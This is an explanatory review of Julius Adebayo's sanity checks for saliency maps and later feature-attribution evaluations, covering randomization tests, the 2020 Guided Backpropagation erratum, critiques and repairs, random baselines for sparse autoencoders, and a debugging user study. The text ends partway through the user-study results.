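# Julius Adebayo's tests of saliency maps and other post hoc explanations

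## What is a saliency map, and does it depend on the model it explains?

Julius Adebayo is a machine learning researcher who studies whether popular methods for explaining neural networks describe those networks faithfully. He and his co-authors published three papers on this question between 2018 and 2022, the first of them on saliency maps. He did this work at MIT and, during a residency, at Google Brain.

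An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and computes a score for each class, such as junco (a small bird), gazelle or corn. It computes these scores through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights that it learns from labelled examples. A large network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it classified a particular photograph as a junco. A post hoc explanation is an attempt to answer that question after training, without changing the model. A feature attribution is a post hoc explanation that gives each part of the input a relevance score. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels.

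If the bright pixels of the map are the ones that drove the score, a developer can use the map to check whether the classifier relied on the bird or on the branch under it. Whether people do catch faults this way is a separate empirical question. Nobody has a known correct map to compare against, because a researcher would already have to know which pixels the network relied on, and would then have no need of the saliency map.

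Before 2018, researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) had no ground truth to measure against, so in *SmoothGrad* they followed earlier papers and inspected "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights should fall on the object and not on the background. They looked through a random sample of 200 images and judged their own method's maps more coherent than those of two of the three rival methods. They also compared the maps for two different objects in one picture, such as a monkey and a spoon. Guided Backpropagation drew the sharpest maps but seemed to do worst at telling the objects apart, and they left the reason open. Researchers had other tests, such as altering the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in the model's score, but they still gave a lot of weight to how a map looked.

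Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed what is wrong with this by printing saliency maps next to the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, so it cannot explain a classifier's decision, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted, and knows that the classifier's answer was "bird", will easily assume that the outline was the reason for that answer.

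### How the methods assign their scores

Write S(x) for the score that the network gives to one class when the input is the image x. The gradient map is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel:

G(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Entries can be positive or negative, and whoever draws the map must decide whether to keep the sign. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for natural photographs by dropping it. They suggested that this was because a bright ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a bright background give gradients of opposite sign, though the ball matters equally in both.

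Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and they have a known blind spot, saturation. Once a feature has pushed the score as high as it will go, a small change to that feature no longer moves the score, so the derivative is near zero even though the feature matters a great deal. One response is to multiply the gradient by the image itself, pixel by pixel (the symbol ⊙ stands for this kind of product):

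x ⊙ G(x)

For a model that only sums weighted pixels, gradient times input is exactly what each pixel contributes to the total. But a pixel whose value is zero always gets zero relevance, so if black is zero, a black ball on a white background will never show up in the map, however much the classifier relies on it. Edges in the photograph can also appear in the map even when the gradient has none.

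Integrated Gradients goes further. The user picks a baseline image b that stands for the absence of any content, usually all zeros, and the method averages the gradient over every blend between the baseline and the real image:

(x − b) ⊙ ∫₀¹ G(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 (pure baseline) to 1 (the full image), and in practice a computer replaces the integral by a sum over a few dozen steps or so. The path passes through the region where the score was still rising, which is how the method gets round saturation. The relevance scores also add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline, a property with the name completeness. For a linear model, G is the same everywhere, so with a zero baseline Integrated Gradients and gradient times input coincide. (Adebayo and colleagues print half that value, because of a stray α under the integral. The order of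 the pixels is the same either way.)

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient itself is computed. An ordinary backward pass starts at the score and works back through the layers to the pixels. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, and the ordinary pass stops at any unit that output zero for the image. Guided Backpropagation stops at those units too, but also discards every negative value that reaches a unit on the way back, with the aim of keeping only what supports the class.

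GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In that layer the network holds a stack of coarse grids, each marking where in the picture some pattern occurs. GradCAM weights each grid by the average derivative of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry patch over part of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies this patch by the Guided Backpropagation map to get fine detail back. SmoothGrad can be added to any of these methods, and averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added.

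Adebayo had already co-authored a test of such methods that did not rely on visual judgment. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks had identical weights and gave identical outputs for every digit, differing only in how the image was coded, so a sound explanation should be the same for both.

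The gradient map and Guided Backpropagation passed. Gradient times input failed because a black background pixel has relevance zero in the original coding, but in the shifted coding its value is −1 and its relevance is minus its gradient. Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the data and different maps when it was zero. Shifting the images by a chequered pattern instead of a constant made the chequers appear in the Integrated Gradients map with either baseline.

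### The two randomization tests

In the 2017 experiment, the model's behaviour stays fixed, so the map should too. In the 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues instead changed the model drastically, kept the image the same, and checked whether the map changed. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if destroying the weights leaves the map unchanged, the map cannot show what the network learned.

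In the model parameter randomization test, the experimenter first computes the saliency map of an image for the trained network and keeps it as the reference. In the cascading version, the experimenter then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computes the map again. The experimenter continues down the network, leaving the earlier replacements in place and recomputing the map after each step, until every layer is random. Comparing each new map with the reference shows how many layers must be randomized before the map changes. The layer-by-layer version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps all the others as trained, which isolates the effect of each layer.

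In the data randomization test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 3, and trains a new network of the same design until it predicts the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy. The network can only do this by memorizing the training images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The experimenter then computes maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If an explanation looks the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it does not explain the relation between scan and diagnosis. One might object that the features that help a network memorize an image could also help it classify the image, in which case some similarity between the maps would not count against the method.

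For photographs, Adebayo and his colleagues used Inception v3, a standard classifier at the time, trained on ImageNet. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 93.9% of the test images. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, one block of layers after another. They also used two kinds of small network, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers, each trained separately on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected one 98.7%. The researchers ran the shuffled-label test only on the small networks. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with the tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

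### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and his coauthors had argued against judging saliency maps by eye, so they compared them numerically. One measure, rank correlation, compares the order of the pixels when each map's pixels are listed from highest score to lowest. It is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values, and the choice between the two matters a good deal.

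SSIM, the structural similarity index, is closer to what a viewer sees. It slides a window, here five pixels wide, over both pictures and compares average brightness, contrast and local pattern. Identical images score 1. Another measure compared the direction of the edges in the two maps. To find out what a low score looks like, the authors compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average on every measure was within 0.005 of zero. So two maps that score well above zero have something in common, though it may just be the photograph they both come from.

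A model with two pixels shows how the signed and absolute correlations can differ. Suppose the score is f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the image is x = (1, 2), and randomization changes the weights from (3, −2) to (−1, 2).

| | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −4) | (−1, 4) |

The gradient equals the weights. By absolute value, the left pixel is more important before the change (3 against 2), and the right pixel is more important after it (2 against 1). The order should change because the model has changed.

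With gradient times input, the right pixel has the larger absolute value both before and after the weights change, by 4 to 3 and then by 4 to 1. It is twice as bright as its neighbour, and changing the weights does not affect that. But both signs reverse, so the right pixel counts against the class before the change and for it afterwards. The rank correlation between the two maps is therefore 1 on absolute values and −1 on signed values. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same numbers here.

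In a real image, random weights reverse only about half of the signs, so the signed correlation drops to about 0 instead of −1. The absolute correlation stays high because pixels with large values still produce large products, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying ImageNet pictures by pairs of random vectors, with no network involved. The products still resembled each other because the picture dominated both. The effect is stronger with MNIST because most of the image is black, and every black pixel scores zero both before and after the weights are randomized.

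### Which methods passed

The gradient map and GradCAM passed. Both changed under cascading randomization and when the labels were random, which broke GradCAM's patches into disconnected pieces. But passing shows little, because any scramble of the weights would also change when the weights change. An anonymous reviewer remarked, in the reports NIPS 2018 published alongside the paper, that the checks could only identify bad explanations and not really good ones.

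Integrated Gradients and gradient times input behaved as expected from the two-pixel model. On Inception v3, the shape of the junco was still visible in their maps after several blocks of weights had been randomized, and SSIM and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layer was randomized, and its curves for the two methods matched the curve for the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), an independent rerun, reports the same result for Integrated Gradients on an Inception model. The correlation was close to zero once the last layer was randomized and did not recover as lower layers were randomized too.

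These two methods do respond to the model, then, since their signed scores change as soon as it does. But the picture, which is what most users look at, hardly changes, especially when it shows absolute values. With networks trained on shuffled labels, the signs on an MNIST digit also changed while the digit stayed clearly legible, and the authors thought an analyst could well take such a map for a legitimate one.

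Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed Adebayo's tests. As reported in 2018, their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. This is compatible with *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, in which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had concluded from a mathematical analysis that Guided Backpropagation largely reconstructs parts of the input image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later disputed whether the test images allow such a firm verdict on any method.

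### The correction of November 2020

The claim about Guided Backpropagation was partly wrong. In November 2020, Adebayo and colleagues posted an erratum on their code page and revised the paper. They wrote that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but not to all weights. Randomizing the lower layers too distorts the map, although even a completely random network produces a map that looks a lot like the input image. They held that the paper's other findings stood.

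Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, had run the test and got different Guided Backpropagation maps from the published ones. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the 2018 implementation, which kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical when the early layers, those nearest the pixels, were random. The NIPS reviewer had asked in 2018, "Was the implementation correct?", because the submitted text described Guided Backpropagation as setting activations to zero, when it should have said gradients. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them, which should not happen wherever GradCAM is zero. It is not known whether either remark concerned the bug that Sixt and colleagues later confirmed.

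The narrower claim is still serious. In their own rerun, Sixt and colleagues found that the Guided Backpropagation map did not change when they randomized the network's last layer. That layer determines which class gets the highest score, so a method whose output does not depend on it can hardly explain why the answer was "junco" and not "gazelle".

The revised paper was never fully corrected to match the erratum. It still contains the claim that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM "show no change regardless of model degradation". The appendix still includes two Guided Backpropagation maps for an X-ray of a child's hand, one from a trained network and one from a network with entirely random weights, and the caption describes them as "virtually indistinguishable". This is hard to reconcile with the erratum, which is the better source to quote on this point.

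## Is the randomization test fair, and how is feature attribution judged now?

According to the erratum, even a completely random network produces a Guided Backpropagation map that looks a lot like the input photograph. Adebayo and colleagues had already given part of the reason in the 2018 paper, where they analysed a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Why some maps hardly depend on the model

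The network has one convolutional layer with a single filter w, a 3 × 3 grid of weights. At every position in a grey image, the filter multiplies the nine pixels under it by its nine weights and adds up the products. Each total goes through a ReLU unit, and the score S is the sum of the positive totals that get through. Write a = 1 for a unit that is on and a = 0 for one that is off. The gradient at the pixel in row i and column j is then

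∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i + k, j + l) · w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1

In this formula, the gradient depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are on, not on the pixel's brightness. Nine units allow only 512 on-off patterns. Across an even patch, such as clear sky, the units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Where the brightness jumps, some units switch and their neighbours do not, so the gradient changes. The outline of the bird therefore appears in the map without any training.

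Adebayo and colleagues drew maps for this network with four methods, including the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and all the maps looked like the output of an edge detector. They suggested that "perhaps" something similar happens in stacked layers, but did not prove it. This explanation must be incomplete, because the gradient map of a deep network does change when the weights do.

Sixt and colleagues proved a result about methods that replace the ordinary backward pass through a deep network with a rule of their own. The best known is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Under a common version, the z⁺-rule, each unit's relevance goes to the units that feed it in proportion to their positive contributions, and negative contributions receive none.

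Suppose each layer has two units, and at every step each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 67% to 33% after one step and 50.2% to 49.8% after five. Starting on the right gives the mirror image. After five steps, the split therefore barely depends on the starting point, which in a real network carries the choice of class.

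Each step multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix C of rank one, which turns every vector v into a multiple of the same vector c:

C = cγᵀ, so Cv = (γᵀv)c

Here v is the relevance arriving from the later layers and c is the pattern that reaches the pixels. The later layers can only rescale that pattern or flip its sign, and normalizing the map for display removes the rescaling.

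Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how closely the vectors converge in practice. They fed random relevance vectors into later layers of two standard ImageNet classifiers and compared the results at the early layers. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) reached at least 0.99. The main exception was DeepLIFT, a method in which positive and negative relevance can influence each other. When the researchers removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because discarding negative values at every layer is not a matrix multiplication. Guided Backpropagation fails through a different mechanism, which Nie and colleagues had analysed.

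They also ran a check that needs no random weights, drawing one map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, using the same photograph and trained network. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. They thought few users had noticed this, partly because the usual test photographs show only one class of object. The problem may be harmless in some applications. For example, local texture could be enough to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan.

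### Objections to the comparison

Criticism of the randomization test began before the main paper appeared. An early workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations, both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded with a note defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent.

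Sundararajan and Taly looked at MNIST, where nearly 80% of a typical image is black and so scores zero whatever the model's weights. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two random positive vectors that are zero in the same half of their positions correlate at more than 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation after randomizing the output layer dropped to around 0.4. Multiplying a digit by two unrelated random vectors gives products that correlate at 0.424, so the remaining correlation came from the digit itself. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

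Adebayo and his co-authors accepted this criticism and reported signed correlations in the main paper. Sundararajan and Taly conceded that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and that researchers needed to work on how to draw the pictures. They also said they had not shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy.

A deeper objection is that a random network's filters already respond to shapes. The 2018 paper cites work in which networks that start from random weights remove noise from a picture after fitting that picture alone. If a random network and a trained one both respond mainly to the digit, an accurate method should produce similar maps for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) give a causal account in which the choice of task confounds the comparison, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the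 experimenter tests it on. MNIST is the extreme case, because its images contain only the digit.

They therefore built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, never from the group that included baboon. They fine-tuned a standard network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network covered both pictures. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed.

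This is good evidence against the original claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It is weaker evidence against the erratum's claim, which concerns only the higher layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared entirely different networks and never randomized just the top layers of one. They also judged example maps by eye. Their other conclusion is harder to dismiss. If both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

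Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the randomization test and occlusion tests. In an occlusion test, the experimenter blurs the patches that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient map and Integrated Gradients, whereas the randomization test ranks them in the opposite order.

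Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. One of its factors depends on the covariance of the two maps, σ_AB, within each small window:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The σ² terms are the variances of the two maps, and C₂ is a small constant. If a method produced only random dots, the covariance would be about zero and so would the SSIM, which counts as an excellent result in the randomization test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so some of the gradient map's success may have little to do with its sensitivity to the weights.

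Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Units with very strong activations will probably still dominate the score under new random weights. The effect can be large in networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, and the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that hardly changed was accurate.

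Five of the six authors had helped to develop LRP, so they too had a method to defend, but the mathematics holds regardless. It does not answer the check with two classes, which involves no random weights. A map that is almost the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" cannot show why the network preferred the cat. The occlusion test may also overrate such a map, because blurring the only object in a photograph will usually lower the network's score for whichever class the map was meant to explain. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is an imperfect standard, as it produces images unlike any the network was trained on.

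They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects the map, and never to rank methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues had written something similar in their conclusion: an unwanted invariance can rule a method out for certain tasks, and they hoped their paper would lead to stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". In their abstract, they made the stronger claim that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", and many later authors have quoted the result in that form.

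### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to keep the idea behind the model parameter randomization test (MPRT) and fix its measurement.

Smooth MPRT averages several maps before making the comparison. The experimenter makes 50 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. They repeat this after each round of randomization and compare the averages with the trained network's average, as before. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the maps, so a method gains less from being noisy. The authors also randomized the network from the bottom layer upwards, so that no trained lower layers kept passing their output to the random ones.

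Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. The experimenter sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many. The experimenter then randomizes the whole network at once, computes a new map and records the relative change:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

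A positive value means the map became more disordered when the network was randomized. The procedure needs only two maps per image and no similarity measure.

Smoothing hurt the gradient-based methods most and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. So noise explains some of the difference found in 2018, but apparently not most of it. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient.

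To find out whether the new versions were better, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the images and the networks, then checked whether each test's scores and rankings stayed the same after slight disturbances and changed after severe ones. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the original test averages 0.61 over their 16 settings, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. The original never came first, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. In some settings, Efficient MPRT did not even rank a purely random map last. All the real methods changed to some degree under randomization, so they passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

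Both repairs have drawbacks. Noise may be a real property of a method that users will encounter in practice, so averaging it away before the test could make the method look better or worse than it is. The entropy score depends on the number of bins and possibly on the size of the object in the image. It also relies on the assumption that a random network should have a more disordered map, which is plausible but differs from the original requirement.

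### How researchers use the test

Researchers have continued to use the test despite these objections. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied it to three object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They scored the change in each map on six visual criteria, such as whether the random network's map still looked like the output of an edge detector. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Integrated Gradients scored 7, 5 and 5. They concluded that the outcome depends more on the object detector than on the explanation method.

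One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and becomes the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a chequered pattern, and SSIM rated the maps as similar because the pattern was similar, even where it had moved. The study used only 15 images and relied heavily on judgment by eye. Still, Padmanabhan and colleagues have a point that a pass or fail applies to a method on a particular network and should not be generalized to the method on other networks.

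Reviews now treat the test as standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which offers a checklist for reporting attributions, describes the two randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. It lists them alongside insertion curves, which show how fast the class score rises as the experimenter restores the pixels of a blurred image in order of their relevance scores. It also mistakenly credits the 2018 paper, rather than Sixt and colleagues, with showing that deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, fails.

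Researchers who propose new methods often run the test on their own work, and some publish unfavorable results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP and tests it on a classifier whose last three layers were randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed at about 1.00, and a comparison of edge directions at about 0.99. Only SSIM fell noticeably, to between 0.45 and 0.56. By the standard of 2018, this would be close to a failure. The paper cites the shortcomings that Binder and colleagues found in the test and treats it as one diagnostic among several.

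The choice of measure can decide whether a method passes the randomization test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a classifier for medical images that produces its own relevance map. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure. The most relevant tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which suggests a pass. The overlap is more informative here, because smooth maps without negative values are bound to have a high cosine similarity.

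*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and compares these distributions instead of the saliency maps. The distance between two distributions distinguishes trained from randomized networks even when their maps look alike. This may help someone studying the method, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the map.

### Random baselines for language models

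The idea is now used most actively outside saliency maps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few "latents" chosen from many thousands. They hope each latent stands for something a person can understand, such as legal vocabulary. To check this, they have another language model describe a latent from examples of text that activate it, then measure how well the description predicts where else the latent is active.

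In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the randomization test to this procedure. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance, and trained new sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. A control in which every word received fresh random noise scored near chance, so the measure does not give everything a high score.

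Trained and random models did differ on another measure, the variety of words that activate each latent. In the later layers of trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they tended to respond to one word or a handful. A latent that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score, but that score isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also raise the objection made about images, that a random network may preserve structure already in its input. In that case, the autoencoder correctly describes structure in the text.

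Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In different versions, they fixed its output directions at random values, fixed its input weights at random values, or let the output directions move only a limited distance from a random start. If the usual scores measured what an autoencoder had learned, these versions should have scored much worse.

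| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gaps are small, but the directions in the version with limited movement were not entirely random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could still be learned. A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues therefore provides firmer evidence. It used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

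*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to interpretability as a whole. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could predict, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The paper proposes running every analysis on randomized copies of the network as well, and reporting a finding only if it clearly exceeds what the copies produce. It calls even this "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them may beat the random copies.

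## Do saliency maps help people find faults in a model?

A saliency map can pass the randomization test and still be useless to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a classifier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether maps help people find faults. They built image classifiers with known faults, checked whether the maps showed the faults, and then showed people the maps and asked them to judge the classifiers.

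Adebayo and his colleagues sorted faults into three classes. Data contamination is a fault in the training data, such as wrong labels or a spurious signal. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as a tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If that hospital treats mostly severe cases, a network can learn to predict severe disease from the tag alone. Model contamination is damage to the weights, such as when a programming error resets some of them to random values. Test-time contamination occurs when the trained classifier receives images unlike its training images.

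In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), one reviewer called this scheme neither sound nor complete. For adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, it is unclear whether the fault lies in the data or the model. The authors limit the scheme to ordinary supervised learning and concede that it may not fit faults with several causes.

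### Four faults and fifteen methods

The researchers tried four faults: two in the data, one in the weights and one in the input. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tested were variants of the gradient map or of modified backpropagation. LIME and SHAP instead alter parts of the picture, record how the score changes and fit a simple model to the results.

To create a spurious signal, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only the backgrounds, the network still predicted the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds, and a good saliency map should show this.

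Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with two reference masks. The strict mask gives all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. The looser mask weights the strict one by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. Across 190 pictures, the average SSIM with the looser mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they concluded that the methods identify the spurious background.

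With the strict mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored far lower. SmoothGrad Squared, which squares the averaged map, scored 0.063, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average, scored 0.075. The paper reports "similar evidence" for the strict mask, but these two are exceptions. The same two variants had the highest scores on the looser mask, 0.89 and 0.98. That mask is partly made from the method's own output, so a high score mainly shows that the map of the background stays the same when an animal is pasted on top.

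The low scores don't prove that the two methods missed the background, either. Squaring makes most values tiny next to the largest ones, and a map with a few bright dots will score low against a uniformly bright mask, wherever the dots are. The result moderately supports the claim of success for 13 methods and leaves it open for two. The support would be stronger with a better baseline. The authors compared the maps with random noise, which scores about zero, but a network that ignored the backgrounds might also have produced maps with some relevance there. *Feature salience* (2026) raises a related doubt. It argues, from experiments with watermarks and image lightness, that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is for the task.

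The second fault was wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the ordinary bird-and-dog data, and test accuracy was 88%, compared with 94% for clean data. They then compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with the right label for it and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so nobody could pick out the mislabelled images by looking at the maps.

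This is less surprising than it sounds, because none of these methods takes the training label as an input. The label can affect the map only through the network's weights, and each image is one of about 8,600 used to train them. A reviewer suggested explaining the network's loss instead of its class score. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, so it depends on the label directly.

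For the third fault, the researchers repeated the 2018 cascading randomization test on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, deconvolution, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and some versions of LRP hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized, which fits the 2020 erratum and the findings of Sixt and colleagues. But a developer would rarely need a map to notice this fault. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that random weights make the predictions wrong, so anyone who monitors accuracy will catch it. They think explanations are useful for finding models that are right for the wrong reasons, which accuracy on similar data cannot reveal.

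The fourth fault was an input from the wrong dataset. The researchers took clothing pictures from Fashion MNIST and compared the maps from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The gradient maps from the clothing and digit networks had an SSIM of 0.70 and a rank correlation of 0.001. Most methods had a rank correlation near zero in this comparison. Guided Backpropagation, at 0.51, was the clearest exception.

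A reviewer asked what to conclude when two maps look alike but rank the pixels in unrelated orders. The most likely explanation is that the outline of the shirt is visible in both, as the digits were in the 2018 tests. The comparison is also somewhat artificial, because a developer with one network and one strange input has no map from a suitable network to compare it with.

The appendix includes small trials of two other kinds of explanation. Training point ranking lists the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. For 50 test images with a spurious background, 91% of the top-ranked examples also had spurious backgrounds, but the authors don't give the share of such images in the whole training set, so this figure is hard to interpret. The result for mislabelled images is clearer. Someone working down a ranked list had to check 11% of the training set on average to find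 one, whereas a random order would take about half. Concept activation (TCAV), which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined with examples, also seemed to detect the spurious background. The authors call both methods promising but say both need much more testing.

### Fifty-four quality testers

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them reported some experience with machine learning. Each played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dogs at a time, with the predicted breeds and the saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, either by choosing one of four prepared answers or by writing their own.

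The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. There was a normal model and versions with each kind of fault. For the spurious model, the researchers gave each of the ten breeds its own scenery, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. The "mislabelled" model was much worse than the one in the computer experiment, because they had randomized all its training labels instead of 10%.

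| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The last row probably has two entries swapped. The appendix gives SmoothGrad a mean of 1.31 there, which is impossible with a median of 2.)

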